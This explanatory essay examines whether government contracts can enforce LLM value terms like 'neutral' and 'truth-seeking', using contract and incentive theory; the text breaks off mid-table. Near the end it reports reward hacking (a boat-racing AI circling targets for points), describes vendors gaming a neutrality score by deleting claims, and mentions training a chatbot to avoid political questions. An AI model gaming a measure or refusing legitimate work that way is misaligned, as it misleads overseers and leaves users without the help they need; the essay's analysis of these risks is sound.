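# Can a Contract Specify an AI Model's Values? Incomplete Contracts and Terms Such as "Unbiased" and "Truth-Seeking"

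## The terms at issue and what a contract can enforce

Governments buy large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, through contracts much like those for other software. Under a US executive order of July 2025, federal contracts for these models must include terms about the model's values as well as its price and security, which require the model to seek the truth and stay ideologically neutral. Other governments use related words, such as "fair" and "trustworthy". A term like this helps the buyer only if someone can tell when the seller has broken it.

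Suppose a federal agency buys a chatbot under a contract term requiring it to be "neutral". An employee asks the chatbot to summarize the debate over work requirements for food assistance. The chatbot writes four sentences on the case for them and nine on the case against, and the employee objects.

Anyone can count the sentences in the answer, but the contract does not mention sentence counts or name any other test of neutrality. To show that the answer was not neutral, the agency would need some idea of what a neutral answer would have been. A neutral answer might give each side equal length, or length in proportion to the evidence, which may well favor one side. The agency would also have to decide whether a single answer can breach the term or only a pattern of them, since the employee could ask the same question again and get six sentences for each side. It would then have to persuade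 its own contracting officer, the vendor, who may reply that the question was leading, and, if the agency ends the contract and the vendor fights it, a judge who has never used the product.

### What the order requires, and why

Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025), directs agency heads to buy only LLMs whose developers followed two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires models to be "truthful" when users ask for facts or analysis, to prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such ..." (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not "intentionally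 encode partisan or ideological judgments" into the outputs unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

Each new federal contract for an LLM must require compliance with the principles. If the agency ends the contract because the vendor did not comply and did not fix the problem within a reasonable time, the vendor pays the cost of taking the system out of service. The order also gives vendors considerable latitude. It sets no test of neutrality or threshold for failing one, and it tells the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which writes the detailed guidance, to allow for technical limitations and avoid over-prescription. Vendors can meet the duty to be open about ideological judgments by disclosing documents such as the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request) or evaluation results.

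The administration's main stated reason is accuracy. The White House argues that Americans will depend on AI to learn and get information, and that ideologies built into a model distort its output. The order singles out DEI, in which it includes both the suppression of facts about race or sex and concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. It cites three incidents. One model changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope and the Founding Fathers, when users asked for pictures. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people while doing so for other groups. A third said that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. A White House fact sheet issued the same day, *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), adds a concern about public trust in AI systems. The order justifies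 using contracts on the grounds that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market but has an obligation regarding those it buys.

These incidents show what the order objects to more clearly than they show what standard a model must meet. A portrait from the period can show that a generated picture of a Founding Father is wrong, but there is no comparable reference for checking the summary of the food-assistance debate. Two of the three incidents also concern image generation, while the order's requirements cover language models. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), points out that OMB's guidance applies to image and audio models only "where practicable", which is odd given what the order complains about.

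### Other buyers, similar words

Both major parties in the United States have drafted terms of this kind, and so have other countries. The White House's *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government* (2020), issued under President Trump's first administration, told agencies to buy and use AI with "due respect for our Nation's values", and the 2025 order says that it builds on that one. Under President Biden, *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Young, 2024), an OMB memorandum no longer in force, told agencies to make vendors of general-purpose generative AI use best practices against "toxic, false, illegal, violent, or otherwise harmful content". The memorandum defines "false" no more than the 2025 order defines "truthful".

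By 2021 the city of Amsterdam had standard clauses for the "fair use" of algorithmic systems. According to a presentation at a European Commission webinar (2021), they require contractors to work to keep "undesired prejudice" out of the data. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), a working document without official standing, call for measures to "detect, prevent and mitigate possible biases" in a system's data. *Legal update no. 327*, from the Australian government's legal service (AGS), describes model clauses that make the seller responsible for a system that operates "on an ethically sound basis".

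Some of these terms are easier to apply than others. The Australian clauses also forbid discrimination on grounds that anti-discrimination legislation protects, and the European ones tie bias to risks to health and safety, harm to fundamental rights, or discrimination that EU law prohibits. A judge can start from statutes when applying those words, but not when applying "ethically sound" or "ideological dogmas".

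### Where a chatbot's answer comes from

Part of the difficulty is that no line of code in a chatbot sets its politics, so a buyer has nothing simple to inspect.

Developers build a model in stages. In pre-training, they train a neural network, a very large collection of adjustable numbers called weights, to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. They choose this text but read almost none of it. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the weights to make the correct tokens slightly more probable. Once it has trained on trillions of tokens, the network can continue almost any text plausibly, and its weights reflect many facts as well as the attitudes of the people who wrote the text.

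Post-training turns this network into an assistant. People write sample answers, or compare two answers and mark the better one, and further training adjusts the weights to make answers like the samples or the preferred ones more likely. Often another model compares the answers, following guidelines that the developer wrote. Somebody has to decide what a good answer to a question about abortion looks like. Training the model to decline such questions is also a decision, so the developer can't avoid making one.

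The system prompt and filters sit on top of the trained model, and whoever runs the product can change them without retraining it. The system prompt may instruct the model, in plain English, to present both sides of political questions. Filters, which are usually separate programs, block some requests and answers. Many products also fetch documents or web pages for the model to draw on. OMB's guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), lists pre-training, post-training, system prompts, filters and changes by third parties among the things an agency may ask a vendor about.

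The employee who complained sees only the final answer. Its nine-to-four split in sentences might reflect the balance of writing on the internet or the preferences of the people paid to compare answers. It could also come from a single line in a system prompt or a filter that cut a paragraph. The answer looks the same in each case, although only some of these causes involve anyone meaning to slant it.

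Answers also change from run to run. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities instead of always choosing the most likely. A different word early on can change the rest of the answer. Small changes to the question's wording, changes to the preceding conversation, and updates to the model also alter the probabilities.

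This matters for proof. Suppose a model gives a lopsided answer to a question 3% of the time. A vendor who reruns an employee's question once has a 97% chance of getting an acceptable answer. An agency that runs it 100 times has a 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ chance, about 95%, of getting at least one lopsided answer. Each side can then produce a genuine printout that supports its case. A term saying that the chatbot "must be neutral" does not settle whether a rate of 0.1%, 3% or 30% is a breach. The European Commission's clauses address this by requiring tests against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen in advance. This is the right approach, though someone still has to choose the numbers.

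The company that makes the promise may not be the one that developed the model, because agencies commonly get models through resellers or inside a larger product assembled by a software integrator. In that case, Vought writes, what the agency can learn and what anyone can fix depend on the "willingness of the actual AI developer to collaborate". According to the law firm Alston & Bird, a draft federal purchasing clause of June 2026 distinguished companies that train a model from those that host it and those that adapt it to a particular use. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, observe that the draft's duties would extend to firms "who may not be party to the prime contract".

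So the company that signs may be promising something about weights it did not train and cannot examine. It can edit its own system prompt, but it has to ask the developer for most other changes. It can't require the developer to make them unless their agreement contains a matching promise.

### Complete contracts, provable facts and two kinds of promise

A complete contract specifies, in enforceable terms, what each party must do in every situation that may arise. An order for 500 boxes of paper at a fixed price, with a delivery date and rules for late or damaged boxes, comes close. An incomplete contract leaves gaps, as when an office hires a caterer to bring "a good lunch" for forty people and the contract doesn't cover what happens if sixty turn up. Practically all real contracts are incomplete to some degree, and most work well enough, but a gap causes trouble when it concerns what the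 buyer cares about most.

Writing more clauses closes only some gaps, because a clause has to refer to facts that somebody can establish. A fact is observable if the parties can see it, and verifiable if they can also prove it to a court or another outside judge. The office manager and the caterer both tasted the soup and know it was bland, so the blandness is observable. It isn't verifiable, because neither can prove it to a judge six months later. A delivery of only thirty lunches is verifiable if somebody signed a delivery note.

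Political slant may fail even the easier test, because the agency and the vendor can read the same thirteen sentences and sincerely disagree about whether they are slanted. The caterer at least knows that the soup was bland, but here the parties have no shared fact to prove. Better records won't help much, because even with logs of exactly what the chatbot wrote, the parties will still disagree about whether to call it slanted.

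The form of the promise also matters. An outcome warranty is a promise that the product will have a stated property. A roofer who guarantees that a roof will not leak for ten years is in breach if it leaks in that time, however careful the work was. An effort standard is a promise to try to a stated degree, without guaranteeing the result. A courier who promises "reasonable efforts" to deliver by noon does not breach the contract merely by delivering at one.

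Amsterdam's clauses contain both an outcome warranty and a duty of effort. The warranty, as quoted in the slides from the European Commission webinar, is that the algorithmic system "will perform accurately and correctly". For bias in the data, the contractor must take only the measures "that may reasonably be expected of it". US drafting has also moved toward duties of effort. In autumn 2026 the General Services Administration, a central purchasing agency, issued a clause that requires "reasonable efforts" (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

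An effort standard is easier for a vendor to sign than an outcome warranty, but it changes what the agency has to prove. The agency can argue that an outcome warranty was breached by using the chatbot's answers, which it has. To show that a vendor fell short of an effort standard, it needs evidence of the vendor's conduct, such as what instructions the people comparing answers received or what the developer did after a bad test result. The developer holds those records, and a reseller may never have seen them. A vendor can also try hard and still deliver a slanted model, in which case it has not breached the effort standard.

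Someone also has to judge whether the supplier has met the terms. Under the European Commission's clauses, the supplier judges whether a system's remaining risks are acceptable, but it must also provide documentation good enough for the buyer or a third party to check compliance. That check could work for "accuracy" on a defined task, but for "neutral" the third party would need a test that both sides accept.

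### What evidence can settle

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether such a test, or a substitute, is available. Economic theory explains why parties leave gaps in contracts and what tends to happen when pay depends on the measurable part of a job. The theory relies on simplifying assumptions and predicts the direction of an effect more readily than its size. Research on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, has reached similar results about machines that optimize an incomplete objective.

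Analysis of the words can show whether "neutral" has any reading that both sides could accept, and court decisions show how judges have treated comparable language. In the US drafting record of 2025 and 2026, vendors and officials argued over particular phrases with money at stake. The phrases that survived are therefore some evidence of what each side thought it could accept, but not of how the models behave.

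Studies that score models for political slant or truthfulness can show whether careful testers using different methods reach the same verdict on the same model, which is roughly what a judge would want to know. Experiments also isolate causes. Researchers train a model on a written rule, or put the rule in its instructions, and check whether the model still follows the rule on questions that its author did not foresee. The experimental settings are usually simpler than a working agency.

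Observed cases, from AI and from older industries with hard-to-verify terms, involve real suppliers and real money. But the sample is skewed because it excludes suppliers who followed a term's wording but not its purpose and were never caught.

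## Economic theory: why contracts leave gaps and who decides in them

If an agency can't enforce the word "neutral" in a contract, writing a longer one might help, depending on why the contract has a gap.

### Where the gaps come from

*On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts* (Maskin, 2002) sorts the usual explanations for gaps in contracts into three groups. The parties may not foresee a situation, or may lack the words to describe it in advance. They may foresee it but decide that covering it costs too much. Or the facts that a clause depends on may not be verifiable.

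In a 1996 article reprinted in Bolton's *Covenant of Good Faith & The Economics of Contracts* (2019), Benjamin Klein separates the "ink costs" of writing a clause from the costs of searching for things that might go wrong and haggling over each one. Tirole's *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts* (2008) builds a theory on the costs of searching. A buyer and a seller start from a standard design that they know may not suit the buyer. Before signing, each can spend money looking for a better one. If the design is unsuitable and neither finds a better one, the buyer discovers the problem after delivery and has to pay the seller to fix it. Tirole gives the example of the price of oil. Anyone can foresee that it may rise, but the parties will index their contract to it only if one of them thinks of doing so.

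In this theory, contracts can be too complete. Some of the thinking done before signing only settles which party will pay for a later change, so both parties together would be better off without it. Sellers also have little reason to point out design flaws that they can charge to fix later. An LLM vendor has probably seen many more awkward political answers than its customer has, and by Tirole's reasoning it won't be eager to list them during negotiations.

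The terms in the US order leave gaps for different reasons. With "truth-seeking", the main reason is that the parties can't foresee what the term will have to cover. Nobody can list the questions that employees will ask in the third year of a contract, and some of the right answers will depend on events that haven't happened yet. Verification is less of a problem, because a court can establish many facts from documents and expert witnesses. A wrong date for a treaty, for example, is easy to prove.

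"Unbiased" is mostly a drafting problem. Bias is a departure from some reference, and the parties could choose one, such as equal refusal rates for mirrored requests from the political left and right, or equal error rates for men and women. They could then settle many disputes by checking the logs. Choosing is hard because every reference rules out another that somebody wanted.

The problem with "neutral" is verification. Even if the agency in the food-assistance example had foreseen the question and spent a year on the clause, it would have had no agreed fact to put before a judge. The three words overlap, so this division is rough, but it suggests that more drafting time could fix much of the problem with "unbiased" and very little of the problem with "neutral", unless the parties replace "neutral" with something else.

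Parties also leave some gaps on purpose, planning to renegotiate when they know more or to let a third party fill in the details. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) lists both plans among the reasons contracts are incomplete. The executive order follows the second by leaving the detailed guidance to OMB. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that AI designers face much the same obstacles when they write a reward function, the formula that scores a system's behavior during training. If they are right, a vendor who promises neutrality faces gaps in both its contract and its instructions for training the model, since neither can cover every question.

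### Who decides when the terms run out

Suppose Congress changes the food-assistance program, and the chatbot describes the new rules in language the agency finds slanted. The contract doesn't mention the new rules, so somebody has to decide whether to change the model.

Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart (1986) and Hart and John Moore (1990) developed the property-rights theory, the standard account of who decides what a contract leaves open. Under this theory, the owner of an asset holds the residual control rights over it, meaning the right to decide anything the contract does not specify. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny 1997) later applied the theory to public services. In an LLM contract, the main asset is the model, and the developer normally owns it. The developer therefore decides what "neutral" means on any question the contract does not settle, unless the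 agency pays for a different decision.

The theory is mainly about how this affects the parties' behavior beforehand. Each can put money into the relationship and expects to bargain later over the proceeds. A made-up example shows the effect.

The agency can adapt its work to the model by retraining caseworkers, rewriting procedures and connecting its records. This costs $4 million and can bring $6 million in benefits, but the benefits come only if someone later adjusts the model to match. The vendor can improve the model for this kind of work at a cost of $3 million, and the improvement is worth $8 million to the agency. Together, the two investments would produce a net gain of $7 million. Neither can go into the contract, because nobody can describe it well enough for a judge. Each party can see what the other has done, and they split evenly any gain that needs both of them to agree.

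If the vendor controls the model, the agency needs its consent to the adjustment. By then the agency would already have spent its $4 million, so the two would bargain over the full $6 million and the agency would get $3 million. The agency foresees this $1 million loss and doesn't adapt. The vendor would sell its improvement for half of what it is worth, $4 million, and come out $1 million ahead, so it makes the improvement.

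If the agency controls the model, it can make the adjustment without asking. It does so because it keeps the whole $6 million. But the vendor is in a weaker position. Suppose that once the improvement exists, the agency could get half its value by using other engineers. Only the other $4 million depends on the vendor, and the vendor's share of that is $2 million. That is less than the improvement costs, so the vendor doesn't make it.

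| Who controls the model | Does the agency adapt? | Does the vendor improve the model? | Total net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | No | Yes | $5 million |
| Agency | Yes | No | $2 million |
| Either, under a complete contract | Yes | Yes | $7 million |

With these numbers the vendor should have control, even though the agency ends up with a service that fits its work badly. If adapting cost $12 million and brought $20 million, the agency should have control instead. Agency control would produce $8 million, while vendor control would still produce $5 million, because the agency wouldn't spend $12 million to receive half of the $20 million. When the contract can't secure the investments directly, control should go to the party whose investment matters more.

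An agency can have some control over a model without owning it. Hart and colleagues point out that a company with the right to run a government-owned prison for some years holds the residual control rights during that time. Similarly, an agency that is allowed to write its own system prompt, or to keep an old version of the model running, can settle some of the questions the contract leaves open. When an agency buys through a reseller, most of these rights belong to the developer.

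### A contractor that cuts too far

Hart and colleagues use the theory to ask when a government should hire a contractor and when it should use its own employees. In their model, a contract fixes a basic service and a price. The provider can put effort *e* into finding ways to cut costs, which saves *c(e)* but reduces quality by *b(e)*, measured in dollars. It can also put effort *i* into finding ways to raise quality, which produces a gain of *β(i)* after subtracting the extra running costs. Both parties can observe all this, but neither can prove it in court. The contract is vague enough that neither kind of change breaches it.

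For society as a whole, each kind of effort should continue until one more dollar of it brings in only one more dollar of benefit. Writing a prime for the benefit from a little more effort, that gives

c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 and β′(i) = 1.

A private contractor can cut costs without permission, and the government bears the loss of quality. A quality improvement is different, because the contractor has to persuade the government to pay for it and gets only half the gain. The contractor therefore chooses

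c′(e) = 1 and ½β′(i) = 1.

The contractor's calculation leaves out the quality loss *b*. Since each extra dollar of effort spent on cutting costs saves less than the one before, the contractor cuts costs beyond the socially optimal point. It also invests too little in improvement.

A government employee needs approval for either kind of change, so the bargaining takes account of any damage to quality. But the employee gets at most half of the net gain, and less if the government can bring in a replacement who uses the same idea. If λ is the share of the gain that depends on this particular employee, the conditions are

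(λ/2)[c′(e) − b′(e)] = 1 and (λ/2)β′(i) = 1.

Employees do too little of both things. It follows that the contractor is always cheaper, while its quality may be higher or lower.

Suppose an LLM vendor can replace the specialists who review politically sensitive answers with cheaper generalists. The change costs $2 million in effort, saves $5 million and makes the service worth $4 million less to the agency. Society loses $1 million overall, but the vendor gains $3 million, so it makes the change. A clause requiring "neutral" answers won't stop it if nobody can prove that the answers got worse. An in-house team would need approval, and the savings minus the damage would leave only $1 million to share. That is less than the $2 million of effort, so the team wouldn't make the change.

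But suppose the vendor could also make an improvement that takes $2 million of effort and is worth $5 million to the agency. The vendor would get $2.5 million for it, so it would go ahead. An in-house team with a λ of one half would get only $1.25 million, so it would not. The vendor's two decisions together produce a net gain of $2 million, while the in-house team produces none, so hiring the vendor is the better choice even though the vendor cuts costs too far.

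Hart and colleagues therefore consider in-house supply clearly better only when two conditions hold. The damage from cost-cutting must come close to cancelling the savings, and either quality improvements must be unimportant or the employees must have incentives about as strong as a contractor's. They think prisons probably meet both conditions. Outside supply is better when cutting costs does little harm, as in garbage collection, or when there is little to cut and public employees have weak incentives. It also does well when the buyer can write down the performance it needs. They give the example of weapons, since a contract can require a weapon to meet specified tests.

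Competition strengthens the case for outside supply if the people who choose the supplier can judge quality. Hart and colleagues expect this to work better for schools than for hospitals, whose patients often can't tell when the hospital has skimped on their care. LLMs are like schools in that an agency can try several on its own paperwork and see which does best. That favors buying from outside, as do the importance of improvements and the expense of training a model from scratch. Political slant is closer to the hospital case, since an agency would have trouble noticing if a model became slightly more slanted.

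Their discussion of foreign policy may be the nearest parallel. A government that hired a private State Department would have to renegotiate the contract whenever it changed its policy toward a country, and the contractor could charge heavily for agreeing. US policy on the values of AI models has also changed with the administration, as the 2024 memorandum and the 2025 order show. An agency that wants its chatbot to follow such changes will pay for each one the contract didn't provide for, though it can at least look for another vendor.

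*Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership* criticizes the assumption that public employees are easier to replace than contractors, and instead attributes their weak incentives to their lack of control rights and to softer budgets. For neutrality, the assumption that both parties can see quality fall matters more. An official who can't tell that the summaries have become more slanted will approve the in-house cut too, so in-house supply loses its main advantage.

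The basic analysis also assumes an official who acts in the public interest. Hart and colleagues relax this assumption to consider bribes and jobs for political supporters. An official who controls what a chatbot writes about politics also faces the temptation to make it favor the governing party. Giving the agency control over the meaning of "neutral" is therefore riskier than giving it control over, say, security settings.

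### Could the parties contract on value instead?

A weak point in the property-rights theory is its assumption that the parties can't describe future events, yet can work out what their investments will be worth. Tirole (1999), in a survey of the field, discusses this tension between rational parties and the costs that supposedly stop them from writing better contracts. Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, object that if the parties can forecast the possible payoffs, they can write a contract about payoffs and fill in the physical details later.

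In Maskin and Tirole's simplest example, a seller will supply something that neither party can describe yet. The right version is worth an amount *v* to the buyer, and any other version is worth nothing. The contract lets the seller name a version when the time comes, and the buyer either accepts it and pays *v* or rejects it and pays nothing. The parties need to foresee only the value, and the seller has an incentive to offer the right version. Maskin and Tirole then prove an "irrelevance theorem", which shows that under certain conditions, parties who can't describe future events do as well as parties who can.

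An LLM contract could borrow the idea by letting the vendor propose how the model will handle a new topic and letting the agency accept at a set price or refuse. The contract would not need to define "truth-seeking" for every future topic, which would deal with much of the foresight problem.

Most cases are harder than the simple example because the value itself may vary, and a buyer who pays according to value will want to understate it. The contract then needs a procedure that makes lying expensive. Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues (2012), in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations*, explain one with numbers that they take from Hart and Moore. A good is worth 14 to the buyer if its quality is high and 10 if it is low. Both parties know which, but a court doesn't. The procedure runs as follows:

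1. The buyer announces the quality. If the announcement is "high", the buyer pays 14 and the matter ends.
2. If the announcement is "low", the seller can let it stand, and the buyer pays 10.
3. If the seller challenges it instead, the buyer pays a fine of 9 to a third party and may then buy the good for 6.
4. A buyer who takes this offer has in effect admitted the lie, and the seller collects the 6 and the fine. If the buyer refuses, the seller pays 9 to the third party and a coin toss decides who gets the good.

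Suppose the quality is high but the buyer has announced "low". If the seller challenges, the buyer pays the fine whether or not it accepts the offer to buy at 6. Buying at 6 leaves the buyer with 8, while a coin toss for a good worth 14 is worth only 7, so the buyer accepts. After the fine, the buyer ends up with −1, compared with zero for telling the truth. The seller receives 15 instead of 10, and so gains by challenging. If the quality is low, buying at 6 leaves the buyer with 4 and the coin toss is worth 5, so the buyer refuses and the seller loses by having challenged. Neither the buyer nor the seller therefore gains by being dishonest, and a judge only has to check who announced what and who paid.

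This objection is serious because the theorem overcomes some failures of verification as well as failures of foresight. Maskin adds, however, that it doesn't put the parties in the same position as a complete contract would, because facts that a court can't check may still prevent that.

One reply is that the parties can renegotiate. When a fine is about to go to an outsider, both parties would rather cancel it and share the money, and if they expect to do so, the fine doesn't deter them. Hart and Moore answered Maskin and Tirole in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999) with a rigorous model of why contracts are incomplete. According to Maskin, this model depends on the parties being unable to rule out renegotiation and being indifferent to risk. He proposes replacing the fine with a large gamble between the two parties, which hurts a party that dislikes risk without giving the other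 an average gain. A federal agency would probably struggle to justify such a gamble to its auditors.

The reply by Aghion and colleagues is more damaging. In their model, each party receives a slightly unreliable signal of the quality, and the buyer's signal is much more accurate than the seller's. Suppose the buyer always reports honestly. A seller who has seen "high" and then hears the buyer announce "low" will conclude that their own signal was wrong, and won't challenge. But then a buyer who has seen "high" can save 4 by announcing "low", so honest reporting can't last, however small the errors are. With a different pattern of small errors, there is an equilibrium in which the buyer always announces "low" and the seller never challenges. Aghion and colleagues prove that for a broad class of goals, including making the buyer pay the true value, some arbitrarily small errors will create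 a bad equilibrium in any step-by-step procedure of this kind.

People also lie in the laboratory. In an early experiment that Aghion and colleagues report, buyers played this game for ten rounds, and in the last five they announced "low" after seeing a high signal 24% of the time when information was perfect and 42% of the time when signals were 90% accurate. *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation* (Aghion, Fehr and colleagues, 2017) found that the procedure failed in a substantial number of cases even with perfect information. The dispute isn't entirely over, since *Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* (2016), a Bank of England staff working paper, argues that people usually know their own preferences better than others do, and that only errors consistent with this should count.

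The errors aren't small for a word like "neutral", because the agency and the vendor may sincerely disagree about whether a single answer is neutral. The procedure would also require both of them to know what neutrality is worth to the agency in dollars, which the agency itself probably doesn't know. Maskin and Tirole's objection is strong for "truth-seeking", where the problem is mostly a lack of foresight, but weak for "neutral".

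Aghion and colleagues also show how ownership can work where such procedures fail. Suppose only the buyer can tell whether the good is worth 14 or 10, and the seller can invest to make 14 more likely. If the good is useless unless the two trade, an efficient contract has to make sure they always do. The buyer will then claim whichever quality brings the lower price, so the price can't depend on quality and the seller gains nothing by investing.

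Now suppose the seller can keep the good if the buyer refuses, and get 10 by using it elsewhere. The seller can ask slightly less than 14, and the buyer will accept only if the quality is high. Raising the quality from low to high then earns the seller almost 4, about as much as it adds to the total, so the seller invests about the right amount. The contract doesn't need to define quality, because the seller's right to use the good elsewhere provides the incentive.

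### Leaving a term out on purpose

Bernheim and Whinston (1998), in *Incomplete Contracts and Strategic Ambiguity*, argue that a well-designed contract often has gaps that the parties could have filled. When a court can't verify some part of the performance, it is often best to leave other parts unspecified, even ones the court could easily verify. One reason, in Rasmusen's summary of their argument, is that a party who could otherwise be exploited can use the missing term as a threat.

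The number of licenses that an agency buys each year is easy to verify. Suppose a vendor can save $3 million by neglecting neutrality. If the contract fixes the number of licenses for five years, the agency has no purchases to withhold when the answers get worse. If the contract lets the agency decide whether to buy licenses for the last three years, and those years would bring the vendor $5 million in profit, the vendor has more to lose than it saves. The agency can stop buying if it notices that the answers are slanted, without having to prove it.

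This works only if the agency would buy less, which it may not do if its staff depend on the product and no rival is ready. The agency could also abuse its freedom by threatening to leave unless the price falls, or by punishing answers that were accurate but unwelcome. A vendor who expects this will charge more at the start or invest less, as in the ownership example. Both sides hold back to some extent because they want to keep doing business together.

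Leaving a term out also avoids the harm a bad term can do. Rasmusen mentions the danger of concentrating a supplier's incentives on whatever the contract includes. Klein adds that courts tend to enforce clear written terms even when the result is contrary to what the parties intended.

Klein's example is a 1919 contract in which General Motors agreed to buy all its closed metal car bodies from one supplier, Fisher Body, for ten years. The price was Fisher's variable cost plus 17.6%. The exclusive arrangement protected Fisher, which had to buy machinery useful only for General Motors' cars. Demand then rose sharply. In his account, Fisher hired workers instead of buying machines and put its plants far from General Motors' assembly plant, because it earned 17.6% on wages and transport. General Motors eventually bought Fisher. An agency that writes a fixed neutrality test into a long contract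 takes a similar risk, because the vendor can insist on the old test if the political questions change.

Vague wording might even help a buyer. *Ambiguous Contracts* (Dütting, Feldman and colleagues, 2024) models a buyer who deliberately leaves it unclear how the contract will reward the supplier's work. If the supplier judges each course of action by its worst possible outcome, the buyer can gain from the ambiguity, and in theory the gain has no upper limit. By the same reasoning, a vendor who doesn't know which reading of "neutral" an agency will adopt might try to satisfy every reading, especially if it might have to pay for taking the system out of service.

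But the result depends on the supplier being very pessimistic. A large developer with many customers can treat one agency's reading as an ordinary business risk. A more anxious developer can decline to bid, or train its chatbot to avoid political questions. Avoiding them is safe under most readings, but it doesn't help an employee who needs a summary of the food-assistance debate.

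## Theory of partial measures: how an agent meets the letter and misses the intent

An agency that can't prove to a judge that a chatbot is neutral may be able to prove facts about a proxy, a measurable stand-in such as a score on a fixed list of political questions. The contract could set a minimum score or a higher price for a higher score. But the vendor could then raise the score without making the answers more neutral. Goodhart's law is that a measure tends to become less reliable once people aim at it. The idea goes back to a 1975 paper by Charles Goodhart on British monetary policy, and economists and AI researchers have since worked out when measures fail in this way and how much harm it does.

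### Effort goes where the measure points

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the skills on the test. The standard models of the time couldn't represent the opponents' worry because they gave the worker only one task. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the worker several tasks that compete for the same attention. If one task earns a bonus, the worker gives up pay by spending time on the others, and so shifts effort away from whatever nobody measures.

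The best contract may ignore even an accurate measure of performance. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's example, a homeowner hires a contractor who can spend time either on care and helpful advice, which can't be measured, or on finishing by the deadline, which can. A job done without any care is worthless to the homeowner, even if it is finished on time. They also assume that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus. On a fixed fee, the contractor has no preference about how to divide that time, and so follows the homeowner's wishes. With any bonus for punctuality, the contractor would spend all of the time on meeting the deadline, so the best bonus is zero.

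This extreme result holds only if the two tasks are perfect substitutes and the unmeasured one is essential. If working on one task makes the other easier, the bonus should be larger. Both situations probably occur with LLMs. Careful fact-checking helps with both accuracy and balance, so rewarding accuracy may improve balance too. But a reviewer who spends an hour on the twenty topics in a neutrality test has less time for the food-assistance question.

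Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest separating the tasks, so that one person does the measurable work under strong incentives and another does the rest for a fixed wage. An agency can partly do this by holding a vendor to strict targets for uptime and security while paying a separate team a flat fee to review political answers. But it can't separate balance from informativeness, because the same model produces both in the same sentence.

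### What a badly aimed score costs

George Baker's version of the theory puts a number on the loss. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, sets it out for contracts between a buyer and a supplier. The supplier chooses how much of two actions to take, a₁ and a₂. Apart from random noise:

- the value to the buyer is f·a = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂;
- the measure is g·a = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂;
- the supplier's cost is ½(a₁² + a₂²);
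- the buyer pays a fixed sum plus *b* for each point on the measure.

The supplier does best by choosing a₁ = bg₁ and a₂ = bg₂. The total surplus, which is value minus cost, is then b(f·g) − ½b²|g|². It is largest when

b = (f·g)/|g|² = (|f|/|g|) cos θ,

where θ is the angle between f and g, drawn as arrows. Putting this rate back into the surplus gives ½|f|²cos²θ. If the buyer could pay for value directly, the supplier would choose a = f and the surplus would be ½|f|². The best contract based on the measure therefore produces a share cos²θ of the ideal surplus.

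Suppose a₁ makes a chatbot's political answers more balanced, a₂ makes them more informative, and the agency values both equally, so f = (1,1). Setting either action to zero means the vendor does what it would do without an incentive.

| What the score rewards | g | Best rate *b* | Vendor's actions | Share of ideal surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance and information equally | (1, 1) | 1 | (1, 1) | 100% |
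| Balance only | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 50% |
| Balance, with a penalty for information | (1, −0.5) | 0.4 | (0.4, −0.2) | 10% |

A test that deducts a mark for every claim one side might dispute would behave like the third score, though nobody would design such a score on purpose. An answer that makes no claims loses no marks, so the vendor can improve its score on the food-assistance question by deleting sentences from the summary. An agency that wants to limit the damage has to keep the incentive weak. If the agency doesn't notice the problem and pays the same rate as in the second row, the vendor chooses (1, −0.5). The value is then 0.5 and the cost 0.625, so the two parties would be better off with no incentive.

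An agency can't validate its score just by checking that it agrees with expert judgments of the models now on sale. A useful measure leads the supplier to do useful things, and correlation alone can't establish that. Gibbons, following Baker, warns against relying on correlation in this way. A firm's earnings and its stock price rise and fall together with the economy, yet a manager paid on earnings may neglect the long-term work that the stock price reflects. Similarly, careful developers may do well today both on the score and with the experts, but that doesn't show what will happen once vendors train their models to raise the score.

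A minimum score also creates a problem because, as Gibbons points out, a worker paid for reaching a target has no incentive to do more after reaching it. A vendor that scores 92 when the contract requires 90 can move its reviewers to other work.

The percentages in the table depend on invented numbers, and this version leaves out competition for attention, which would make the results worse. But in real contracts too, a measure can be precise and easy to verify and still be of very little use.

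### The reward function as a contract

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a reward function to a contract in which the designer is the principal (the party who wants something done) and the AI system is the agent. They cite a boat-racing game in which OpenAI rewarded a system for points. The system scored highly by circling around targets without finishing the race. They regard such failures as routine and largely unavoidable, for much the same reasons that contracts have gaps.

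| Why a contract has gaps | Counterpart in a reward function |
|---|---|
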